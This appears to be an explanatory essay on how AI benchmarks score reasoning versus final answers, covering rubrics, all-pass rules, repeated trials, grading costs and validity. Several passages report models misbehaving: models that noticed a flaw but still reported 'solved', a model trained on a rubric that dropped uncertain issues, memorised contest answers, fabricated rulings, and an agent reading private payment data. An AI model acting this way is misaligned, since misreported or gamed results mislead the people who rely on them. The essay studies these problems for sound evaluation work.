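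One model writes a brief memo concluding that the retailer can leave because the notice was on time. The memo omits the late rent, the one point on which the retailer could lose. Another model writes a cautious memo that discusses both the late rent and the letter, concludes that the letter doesn't excuse the late payment, and advises the retailer to stay.

| Criterion | Points if the conclusion counts most | Points if the argument counts most | Brief memo | Cautious memo |
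|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that the retailer can leave | 5 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Finds the clause and its conditions | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows that the notice was on time | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Weighs the late rent against the letter | 1 | 4 | No | Yes |

With the first set of weights, the brief memo scores 9 out of 10 and the cautious memo 5. With the second, the brief memo scores 6 and the cautious memo 8. The memos differ only on the first and last criteria, so the brief one ranks higher whenever the conclusion is worth more than the counterargument. The ranking can therefore reverse even if no judge makes a mistake. Benchmark developers should publish their weights and check whether reasonable changes to them alter the ranking.

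### Benchmarks from medicine, law and data analysis

*HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) contains 525 tasks that clinicians might bring to ChatGPT, such as choosing a treatment or writing a note. At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each task. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-5.4 does the marking, according to a physician's review of the work (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026).

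Physicians in the relevant specialty also answered the tasks, with web access and no time limit but without AI. ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.4, scored higher than the physicians in all three categories.

| Type of task | ChatGPT for Clinicians | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on patient care | 51.0 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 56.3 |

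A short, correct note loses points for every listed item it leaves out, so the physicians' 32.1 for writing doesn't mean that two thirds of their notes were wrong. GPT-5.4 also graded responses from a system built on GPT-5.4, which could have favoured that system, although Soskin Hicks and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that OpenAI's models found difficult. The scores combine advice and reasoning, so they don't show how often sound advice came with poor reasons.

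Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, takes a stricter approach in its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). An agent, a model that can use tools such as a file editor, receives a short instruction and a folder of documents and has to produce a finished piece of legal work. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task in which the agent reviews contracts before a fictional $458 million takeover. The folder contains nine planted legal issues, and the rubric has 57 criteria about facts, severity, financial exposure and recommended action.

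The agent completes the task only if it meets all 57 criteria, so both lease memos fail. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is incomplete rather than 80% useful, because one of the missing risks could change the terms of the deal.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* reports results from November 2026 on 120 private LAB tasks. GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each graded all the work, and the scores are averages of their grades.

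| Model | Criteria passed | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% |

LAB's public tasks have about 60 criteria each. Assuming the private tasks are similar, a model that passes 96.3% of criteria would complete about 10% of the tasks (0.963⁶⁰) if its failures were independent. Gemini 4 Argon completed 27%, so its failures must cluster in some tasks.

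The all-pass rule also magnifies errors in the rubric. Harvey recently removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private tasks. If each was in a different task, a perfect agent could have completed at most 103 of the 120 tasks, or 86%. The rule also does little to distinguish weaker models. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported a separate run of LAB in July, in which 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks. The share of criteria passed can still distinguish such models, so a benchmark should report both that share and the share of tasks completed.

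AA-AnalystAgent, a data-analysis benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scores only the final answer. An agent works through spreadsheets and reports to answer 80 questions on subjects such as health spending and company finances. It gets five attempts at each question, and the question counts as solved only if all five are right. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) put Claude Opus 5 first in August with 54%, and its *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* now has GPT-6.2 Astra first with 62.5%.

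To find out why models failed, Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 unsuccessful attempts by ten models. In 57% of them, the model had settled early on a wrong source or interpretation and kept to it. The answer score alone doesn't show why an attempt failed. The company published no such analysis of the successful attempts, so we don't know how many correct figures came from a doubtful method. An answer key can also penalize an agent that chooses a different but defensible method and gets a different total.

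### When the conclusion and the reasoning earn different marks

*FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) is a finance benchmark with 290 templates for problems such as compound interest. It scores steps and final answers separately. A program matches the steps of a response to those of the reference solution. A pair of steps earns credit for similar wording, but only if their results are within 5% of each other. The combined score, ChainEval, gives the steps 90% of the weight and the final answer 10%.

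| Model | Correct answers | ChainEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.7% | 65.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.3% | 67.2 |
| Fin-R1 | 52.8% | 58.1 |
| Fin-o1 | 52.8% | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 54.0 |

GPT-4.1 answered the most questions correctly, while GPT-5-mini had the highest ChainEval score. Fin-R1 and Fin-o1 answered equally well but were 17 points apart on ChainEval. Some of that gap may come from phrasing, since a correct step loses credit when its wording differs from the reference.

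When financial experts rated both the answers and the steps in 100 responses from five models, the two sets of ratings agreed much more closely, with a rank correlation above 0.94. Xie and colleagues had chosen the models to range from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation more likely. The problems are also calculations with a known method, so the result may not hold for tasks that call for judgment.

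The BenGER results give a rough idea of how often an answer passes despite a wrong conclusion. Nagl and colleagues gave 12 models 531 short questions about German law that each required a yes or no and an explanation. A language model graded each answer on its conclusion, legal knowledge, application of the law to the facts, and clarity. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 86% of the questions but gave the right yes or no on only 81%. If both figures cover the same questions, at least about 5% of its answers passed with the wrong conclusion. The true share is higher if some answers with the right conclusion failed.

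Lee and colleagues built a larger test, LEGIT, from 24,406 Korean court judgments. They used a model to turn each judgment into a tree of legal issues, with the court's final order at the top. A response earns 5 points for the right order, up to 2 for mentioning the issues below it, and up to 3 for resolving them as the court did. A response that guesses the order correctly but discusses no issues gets 5 out of 10, the same as one that resolves every issue correctly but gets the order wrong.

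The issue scores correlated with the correctness of the predicted order, as we would expect if good analysis leads to good predictions. They also differed between responses that were equally wrong about the order. In one case, a company in debt had settled with one creditor at the expense of the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and EXAONE 3.5 both predicted the wrong order, but Gemini identified all three legal conditions for cancelling the deal, while EXAONE identified only one.

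### Checking what an agent did

A grader can evaluate an agent that acts on a computer system by checking the system's final state or reading the log of the agent's actions. Suppose an agent has to change an item's price in a shop's database from $15 to $16. The reference solution searches for the item, edits the price and saves the record.

| What the agent does | Final state is correct | Actions match the reference | No forbidden action |
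|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference solution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes the price with one direct command | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reads customers' payment details along the way | Yes | No | No |
| Follows the reference, but the save fails | No | Yes | Yes |

Checking only the final state accepts any route, including one that exposes private data. Matching the log against a reference rejects the direct command, which is a valid solution, and accepts the failed save. A better method is to check the final state and search the log for a short list of forbidden actions.

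Artificial Analysis's version of EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of office workflows, scores only the final state of the databases. AutomationBench, which covers 657 tasks in business software, comes closer to the combined approach. According to Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, an agent earns credit for each objective it completes but gets none for a task in which it breaks a safety rule.

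Neither the final state nor a list of actions shows whether the agent had good reasons, so PhysicianBench adds a rubric. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the benchmark as 100 cases in a simulated patient-record system, with 670 checkpoints in total. A program checks the records, the rubric covers the reasoning and documentation, and the agent must pass every checkpoint in a case. An agent that orders the right drug but doesn't record a required justification would fail the case.

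### Length, polish and missing criteria

A longer response has more chances to meet a criterion, so a rubric can reward a model for writing more. HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. OpenMFM reports that moving GPT-5.4 from low to medium verbosity added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points before the deduction. If all the extra text was beyond the limit, the deduction was

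1,300 / 500 × 1.47 ≈ 3.8 points

which cancels almost the whole gain. Raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting added between 5.6 and 7.3 points, and OpenMFM attributes this to better content instead of length. The deduction is a blunt tool, though, because a complicated case may need a long answer.

Polished language can mislead people as well as models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models wrote judgments for a Polish exam for appeal board members. The human examiners at first thought the texts looked legally valid. On closer reading, they found the reasoning inconsistent and often without a legal basis.

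Narrow criteria help because a judge has to look for something specific. Lee and colleagues had ten models grade the same responses, either issue by issue or with a single mark from 0 to 10. The models agreed with each other more when they graded issue by issue, even though they could read the whole court judgment when giving a single mark. They still tended to be too generous, and sometimes accepted a legal concept that only resembled the right one.

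Agreement between model judges doesn't show that they are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examined model responses to human-rights cases about free expression. The model judges agreed with each other far more than with trained annotators. They scored the responses too highly on the hardest step, deciding whether a restriction was proportionate.

Who writes the criteria also matters. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. The survey warns that scores are too high when the same model writes the rubric and does the scoring.

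Even a good rubric can miss serious errors, because no one can list every false statement a model might make. The lease memo could contain an invented court ruling and still meet all four criteria. In the latest version of its LAB test, Artificial Analysis compares each document with the source files and gives no credit to any that contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every criterion.

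Training on a rubric can make omissions more common. Lee and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to earn higher LEGIT scores. After training, it got more orders and issues right but mentioned fewer issues, even though mentioning them earned points. The model probably learned to avoid uncertain points because a mistake on one issue could lead to the wrong final order. A lawyer would not want those points left out, because they are often the ones the other side will raise.

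### Criteria that assume one school of thought

A rubric usually reflects the views of the people who wrote it. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because HealthBench's physicians gave no clear reason for ranking one item above another, and proposes deriving the criteria from published medical guidelines. This makes the choices easier to check, but the rubric then reflects the views behind the guidelines. Guidelines also differ between countries. *ClinConsensus* (2026) offers 2,500 cases based on Chinese clinical practice, partly because HealthBench doesn't cover China's guidelines.

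A rubric can also impose an order of argument. In *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice, some criteria give points only if the reasoning follows a set sequence, while others accept any order that doesn't affect the conclusion. A fixed order is reasonable when one step depends on another. PLawBench also scores the reasoning separately from the conclusion, so a response with an unexpected conclusion can still earn points for a sound argument.

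Another remedy is to leave out contested questions. Lee and colleagues excluded cases about damages and shares of blame, where Korean judges have discretion. This makes the answer key more reliable, but the score is then weak evidence of how a model handles such cases.

For contested questions, graders can judge whether the conclusion is consistent with the response's own reasoning instead of whether it agrees with a set answer. In the lease example, the criterion "concludes that the retailer can leave" would become "reaches a conclusion that follows from its reading of the late rent and the letter". The cautious memo would then score 10 out of 10 with either set of weights, and the brief memo would score 4. This change is fair only if experts agree that both readings of the letter are defensible. If the law is clear, graders should penalise the wrong conclusion.

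### When experts disagree about the marks

Experts can also disagree about how good the same argument is. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld (2024), in which 23 graders marked 15 German law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of marks were within a point of the exam's mean mark. The pass mark is 4, so an exam with a low mean could pass with one grader and fail with another.

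Averaging marks from several graders would make scores more reliable. If the marks follow a normal distribution, an average range of 6.47 among 23 graders implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The average of three independent graders would then have a standard deviation of 1.7 / √3, or about 1 point, and would fall within a point of the mean about 70% of the time. Nagl and colleagues checked their model judge against three blind human reviewers for each of 45 solutions, and found a correlation of 0.76 between the judge's marks and the human ones.

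Specific criteria reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers high-stakes professional questions, experts decided whether each criterion was present in a response. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589 and with the best model judges at about 0.60.

Korean lawyers agreed much more closely on LEGIT, with a score of 0.87 on a related measure. They only had to decide whether a response mentioned an issue and matched the court's conclusion on it, not whether the court was right or how good the argument was. The 0.87 is also for total scores, which tend to be more stable than scores on single criteria, so it isn't directly comparable with the PRBench figure.

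An average can hide a real disagreement among experts. If half of them give the cautious lease memo 10 and the other half give it 5, the average is 7.5, which none of them gave. If a benchmark publishes the individual marks, readers can see the split and check whether a model's rank depends on which experts they follow.

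## Stronger final-answer tests and the cost of each design

Two law graders can give the same exam very different marks, but a program that compares a profit of $240 with the answer key gives the same result every time, at almost no cost. The result doesn't depend on how well the model writes, or on whether it added up the takings or worked out the profit on each batch. But a right answer can also come from luck, memory or a faulty method. Designers can make that less likely in several ways, which the table applies to the shop problem.

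| Method | Change to the shop problem | What it catches | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are hard to guess | Ask for the profit in cents on many items with irregular prices | Blind guesses | A faulty argument that leads to the right number |
| Fresh numbers | Change the quantities and prices | Memorised answers, and methods that work only for some numbers | A memorised method |
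| Repeated trials and variants | Ask several times and in several wordings | Occasional luck | A shortcut that works every time |
| Solvable and impossible pairs | Add a version in which the shop buys 40 items and sells 45 | Calculating without checking the facts | A refusal for the wrong reason |

Even plain final-answer scoring takes some care. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) scores answers to new mathematics contests with a program that converts each answer into a mathematical expression and tests whether it equals the key, so that 1/2 and 0.5 both count. A language model also compares each answer with the key, and a person checks any answer on which the program and the model disagree. A typical contest has only 30 problems, so a few misread answers could change the ranking. Artificial Analysis also uses a language model in some of its tests to check whether answers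 are equal.

### Answers that are hard to guess

The guessing formula showed that harder tests need answers that are harder to guess. If a model can solve only 10% of the problems and guesses on the rest, a guess must succeed less than about once in 900 tries to keep guesses below 1% of its correct answers.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, has problems of this difficulty. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code, then submits one answer of a stated type, such as a number.

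Using questions with large numerical answers prevents blind guesses but not educated ones. For example, the Tower of Hanoi with 30 discs takes 1,073,741,823 moves. A model can find by trial that 1, 2, 3 and 4 discs take 1, 3, 7 and 15 moves, notice that each number is one less than a power of two, and calculate 2³⁰ − 1. The answer is right, although the model has no argument that the pattern continues. Access to Python makes this approach easier, because the model can calculate many small cases.

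A forum post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, makes a similar point about o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The model scored 32% on FrontierMath with tools, but the post's author thought it was worse at contest proofs than they had been in ninth grade. This is one person's impression of an old model, but it is consistent with the gap between answers and proofs that Dekoninck and colleagues measured in models of that period.

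Hard problems also make the answer key harder to get right. The wiki systems-analysis.ru reports that another mathematician reviewed each FrontierMath problem without knowing who wrote it. A second review of 35 problems still found two wrong answers, six cases of missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

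An error in the answer key does more damage when the answer is hard to guess, because a model that solves the problem properly has almost no chance of matching the wrong value. Digital Applied (2026) reports that every model's score rose after the corrections while the rankings stayed similar, which suggests that the old key had mostly rejected correct answers. Publishing the solutions would help outsiders find such errors but would also let models memorise the answers.

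Secrecy also makes the results harder to reproduce. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI holds back, and Epoch AI needs written permission to share them with anyone else. Another laboratory could apply the same scoring rule but couldn't rerun the test.

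### Fresh numbers and fresh problems

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, turned GSM8K problems into templates. Filling a template with new numbers guards against memorised answers and can also expose a faulty method. Suppose the shop sells 20 items at $24 and 20 at $12, and a model multiplies the average price, $18, by 40. Its answer of $720 is correct because the two batches are the same size. With the original quantities of 30 and 10, the same method still gives $720, but the correct figure is $840. If a shortcut works for half of the number sets and a model has to solve four versions, the shortcut has about a 6% chance of passing. EngTrace uses 15 problems per template, which makes passing by luck even less likely.

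Balunovic and colleagues prefer problems from contests held after a model's release, because altered problems still call for the same pattern of reasoning. To look for memorisation, they compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, using human contestants' results to allow for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than their 2025 results would predict, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher.

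Even new contests repeat some old ideas. Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025, mostly easier ones, closely resembled problems already online. Evaluators who use contest problems don't have to write their own, but designers of business problems have no such supply and will usually need templates.

### Repeated trials and close variants

A model that guesses among six options is right one time in six, but it is right four times in a row only one time in 1,296. Requiring a model to succeed on every attempt therefore removes most lucky guesses. It also shows how reliable the model is, which a single attempt can't.

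Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, apply this rule to questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones at the front with no steam. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

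The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, they reached 100%. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all four versions, they averaged 85.8%. The strict rule also separates models that score about the same under the lenient one. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lenient score was always at least 98.5%, while the strict score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

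The size of the drop suggests that the best models' errors cluster in a few groups that are difficult for them. If the strict rule requires four correct tries at each of four versions, a model must give 16 correct answers to pass a group. With 97% accuracy and independent errors, it would pass only 61% of the groups, and the best models passed many more. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of all wrong answers came from visual perception, and that extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the most common mistakes were misjudging position or direction (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

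Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This makes differences between models easier to detect, but it also makes models look less reliable than they would on a random selection of easy questions, so these scores aren't error rates for everyday questions.

Repeating a problem doesn't expose a shortcut that a model uses every time. In the inequality problem described earlier, o4-mini assumed that the maximum must occur when all the numbers are equal. It could repeat that argument in four tries and get the right answer each time. The designer might catch the shortcut with a variation where the maximum lies elsewhere, as with the sum of two squares, but not by changing only the wording or the numbers.

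Repeated answers to the same problems also add less information than the same number of answers to new problems. Balunovic and colleagues had each model answer 130 contest problems four times and treated the 520 answers as independent, which gives GPT-5's 91.3% a margin of error of 2.4 points. If a model always gave the same answer to the same problem, the repeats would add no information about how it does on other problems, and the margin would be 4.9 points. The true margin is between these two. The intervals for Humanity's First Exam avoid this problem because they come from resampling whole groups of questions.

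### Pairs of solvable and impossible problems

All these methods assume that every question has an answer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, tested whether models notice when a question has none. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each pairing a valid problem with a flawed version that differed in a single value or assumption. Two independent programs had to agree on every numerical answer to within one part in a million. Models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

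In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, and the loads make its left end rise by 3.49 mm. The flawed version includes a gauge reading that shows this end moving down by 2.84 mm. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the reading in its calculation. Claude Sonnet 5 took it as evidence that the end had stayed down. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction, but then ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved".

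That last response was typical of the newer models' failures. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, and 11 gave the answer to a corrected problem. An engineer reading the reply would see the warning, but a program reading only the status would miss it. Final-answer scoring can catch the wrong status, but only the written text shows whether the model missed the flaw or noticed it and carried on.

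Solving problems and rejecting impossible ones are partly separate skills. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 flawed problems and Claude Opus 4.8 only 7, but on another set of 25 valid problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16. The test needs the valid versions as a control, because a model that refused to answer anything would reject every flawed problem. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems but also 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

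The result also depends on how the model can report a flaw. In a second round, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model for the type of defect and a reason. The table compares the two formats, using runs from the same period.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, original format | Flawed problems rejected, new format | Valid problems solved, original format | Valid problems solved, new format |
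|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The new format may have prompted the models to check the problem as well as giving them a better way to report what they found. Sonnet 5.5 showed no clear gain, handling both versions correctly in 26 pairs before the change and 25 after.

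The scores also varied between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in the second round with the same prompt. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its results normally vary that much. A designer who uses such pairs should repeat the test before drawing conclusions about a model.

### What each design costs

The main costs of a benchmark are writing the questions, running the models and marking the responses. The table gives some published figures and the equivalent amounts per item.

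| Item | Published figure | Cost per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer to a contest problem, GPT-5 | $4.83 for an average contest of 32.5 problems | 15 cents | Balunovic and colleagues |
| Olympiad proof chosen from 32 drafts, GPT-5 | $53.61 for six problems | $8.94 | Balunovic and colleagues |
| Model judge's grading of a proof, GPT-5 | $117.77 for 292 proofs | 40 cents | Dekoninck and colleagues |
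| Expert grading of a university-level proof | Over 1,000 hours for more than 1,300 proofs | About 45 minutes | QEDBench |
| Question for Humanity's Last Exam | $500,000 in prizes for 2,500 questions | $200 | Balunovic and colleagues, Faisal |

Most of the 60-fold difference in price between a proof and a short answer comes from generating 32 drafts of each proof. Each draft cost about 28 cents, including its share of the contest in which the model picked the best one. That is less than twice the price of a short answer, even though the olympiad problems were harder. One grader estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without the extra drafts. The longer response times described earlier seldom matter in a benchmark.

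Marking makes a larger difference. Dekoninck and colleagues give only a total for the whole set, so it is unclear whether the GPT-5 fee of 40 cents per proof covers a single verdict or all five runs behind the majority vote. If it covers all five, one verdict costs 8 cents. Qwen3-235B, an open model, graded the same proofs for $3.79 in total, or just over 1 cent each. Its single verdicts matched the human ones 81.8% of the time, compared with 89.3% for GPT-5. The cheaper judge could still be useful for a first pass, with a better judge or a person rereading the uncertain cases.

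Experts are by far the most expensive graders. Thirteen experts spent four weeks grading the Open Proof Corpus, roughly 430 gradings each, counting a proof twice if two people read it. QEDBench's 45 minutes per proof often covers two readers, but even half that time would add up quickly. At these rates, a benchmark of 1,000 responses would cost about $150 to run with short answers. Grading written solutions would add about $400 with a GPT-5 judge, or 750 hours of work with experts. The prices date from 2025 and the problems differ, so only the rough proportions are likely to hold for another benchmark.

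The stronger final-answer tests take less work to mark but more computation to run. Four tries at each of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam require 2,176 responses per model. Each engineering pair needs two calls of up to 45 minutes each, so a single run of 30 pairs could take a model up to 45 hours.

Templates take a lot of work to set up but little work per problem. Yang and Wang had to build two solvers for each type of problem, but could then generate as many pairs as they liked. Step scoring makes references more work to write, because someone also has to check the intermediate results. The shop problem has one final answer but six milestones, any of which could be wrong.

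Benchmarks need maintenance after publication. Corrections to FrontierMath covered 147 problems, and Yang and Wang cite an audit that revised almost half of Humanity's Last Exam. Questions also become too easy as models improve. Rojas reports that Google is running a three-week public competition, with $50,000 worth of merchandise as prizes, to find new questions for Humanity's First Exam. Google also keeps 432 of the exam's 544 questions private so that developers can't train on them.

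### Scoring every answer and reading a sample

A designer can have a program check every final answer and have experts read the steps in only a random sample of the correct ones.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses and 900 have the correct answer, so A = 0.9. Experts read 100 of those 900 and find a fault in 20, so f = 0.2. By the formula S = A(1 − f), the estimated share of responses with a correct answer and sound steps is

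S = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Both A and f come from samples, so both add some uncertainty. The standard error of S, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another, is approximately

√[A² × f(1 − f)/100 + (1 − f)² × A(1 − A)/1,000]

= √[0.81 × 0.0016 + 0.64 × 0.00009] ≈ 0.037

The 95% confidence interval for S therefore runs from about 65% to 79%. If the experts had instead read 100 responses drawn from all 1,000, without using the answer check, the standard error would have been

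√(0.72 × 0.28/100) ≈ 0.045

with an interval from 63% to 81%. They would have had to read about 149 responses to match the precision of the mixed design. At 45 minutes each, the automatic check saves about 37 hours of expert time.

The saving is larger when the model gets more answers wrong, because experts don't spend time on responses that have already failed. If half the answers were correct and f were still 0.2, the standard error would be 0.024 with the mixed design and 0.049 without it. If nearly all the answers were correct, the two designs would be almost equally precise.

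In the original example, about 96% of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the 100 expert readings. Scoring 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 would lower the standard error only from 0.037 to 0.036, but reading 400 correct responses instead of 100 would lower it to about 0.020. Comparing two models takes more reading than scoring one. With 100 readings per model, the difference between two such models has a standard error of about 0.052, so a gap of less than 10 points could easily be due to chance.

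The calculation assumes that a response with a wrong answer never counts as sound. That is reasonable for the shop problem, where a profit of $340 must come from an error somewhere. It fails if the answer key is wrong, as it often was in the first version of FrontierMath, or if experts could defend more than one conclusion, as with the lease memo. Experts can test the assumption by reading some of the rejected responses too. If w is the share of wrong answers that turn out to have a sound solution, the formula becomes

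S = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)w

If experts read 20 of the 100 rejected responses and found 2 of them sound, w would be 0.1 and S would rise from 0.72 to 0.73. The standard error would still be about 0.037. Reading the 20 responses would take about 15 more hours, and each sound one would also point to a question whose answer key needs checking.

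## What each kind of score lets a benchmark claim

If experts estimate that 72% of a model's responses are both correct and sound, the figure describes how the model handled one set of problems, but readers usually want to know more. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions. Hardly anyone cares about those particular questions, and people report the number because they expect it to hold for other questions.

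Going from the score to the wider claim takes an argument. Suppose the makers of a set of problems like the shop one claim that a model can analyse a small company's finances. They are relying on three links:

1. The task represents the ability, so working out profits from prices and quantities is a fair sample of financial analysis.
2. The score reflects the task, so a response earns a high mark for doing the task well and not for a lucky guess or neat formatting.
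3. The result carries over to other companies' figures, other prompts and other conditions.

One broken link is enough to defeat the claim, however strong the others are.

### Does the task represent the ability?

A benchmark's makers must define an ability before anyone can judge whether a task represents it. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were open to dispute. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. These figures are approximate, because pairs of the 29 reviewers agreed only moderately when they read the same paper (a kappa of 0.524). Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

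The definition also determines whether a model should lose marks for a poor explanation. It should if the ability is writing a report that a client can check, but not if the ability is only finding the right profit.

Many abilities have several parts, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately. In their example, GSM8K, the benchmark's makers describe the difficulty as a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest removing the arithmetic by having the model answer with an expression for the scoring program to evaluate.

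For the shop problem, the model would submit 30 × 24 + 10 × 12 − 40 × 15. This design falls between final-answer scoring and step scoring because it tests the plan without needing a judge. It also accepts the shopkeeper's other route, 30 × (24 − 15) + 10 × (12 − 15). A wrong expression can still give the right number, since 10 × 24 is also 240. The program can detect this by changing the lower price from $12 to $13 and evaluating the expression again. Both correct expressions then give the new profit of $250, while 10 × 24 still gives 240. The method works only when the whole plan can be written as a formula, so it would not help with a judgment about whether to close the shop.

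### Does the score reflect the task?

Final-answer scoring is often less accurate than it looks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had physicists review answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. In most cases, the grader, the reference solution or an unclear question was at fault. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Part of the rise may come from dropping flawed questions, but the original score clearly understated the model's physics ability. The physicists read the models' responses as well as the questions and the answer key, so written solutions can help benchmark makers correct final-answer scores even if nobody scores the steps.

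Pass/fail scoring can also discard useful information. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) re-scored released runs from eight agent benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, where each run earns a contest score, the ten best agents tied when scored only on whether they beat the median human, but their contest scores still separated them. Benchmark makers whose top models are tied should therefore check whether the outcome can be scored more finely before adding step scoring.

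Step scoring makes it harder to earn a high mark by luck, but the mark also depends on whether the model writes clear prose, follows the required format and, as the Tower of Hanoi dispute showed, fits everything into the space available. For format, Bean and colleagues recommend that designers measure how much the required format changes performance, check that the program or model extracting the answers is accurate, and allow retries.

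Evaluators need to be careful about what they ask for in a retry. Suppose 700 of 1,000 responses are correct, but the program can't read another 120. The evaluator returns those 120 and asks the model to put the same working into the right format, and 100 of them turn out to be correct. The score rises from 70% to 80%, so formatting errors had lowered it by 10 points. If the evaluator had asked the model to solve the problems again, some of the gain could have come from a second attempt at the mathematics.

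An evaluator can also test exposition separately by giving the model rough notes of a sound solution and asking it to write the solution up for the usual grader. If the grader rejects 15% of these write-ups, the problem must be in the writing or the grading, because the model already had the solution. A person can read the rejected write-ups to find out which.

### Does the result carry over?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist interviewed about his book on benchmarks in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), considers benchmarks broken but fixable. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that their main scientific product has been rankings of models, because absolute scores rarely hold up on a new dataset.

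The evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers collected new test images for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Hardt cites a harder test using ImageNot, a dataset that resembles ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

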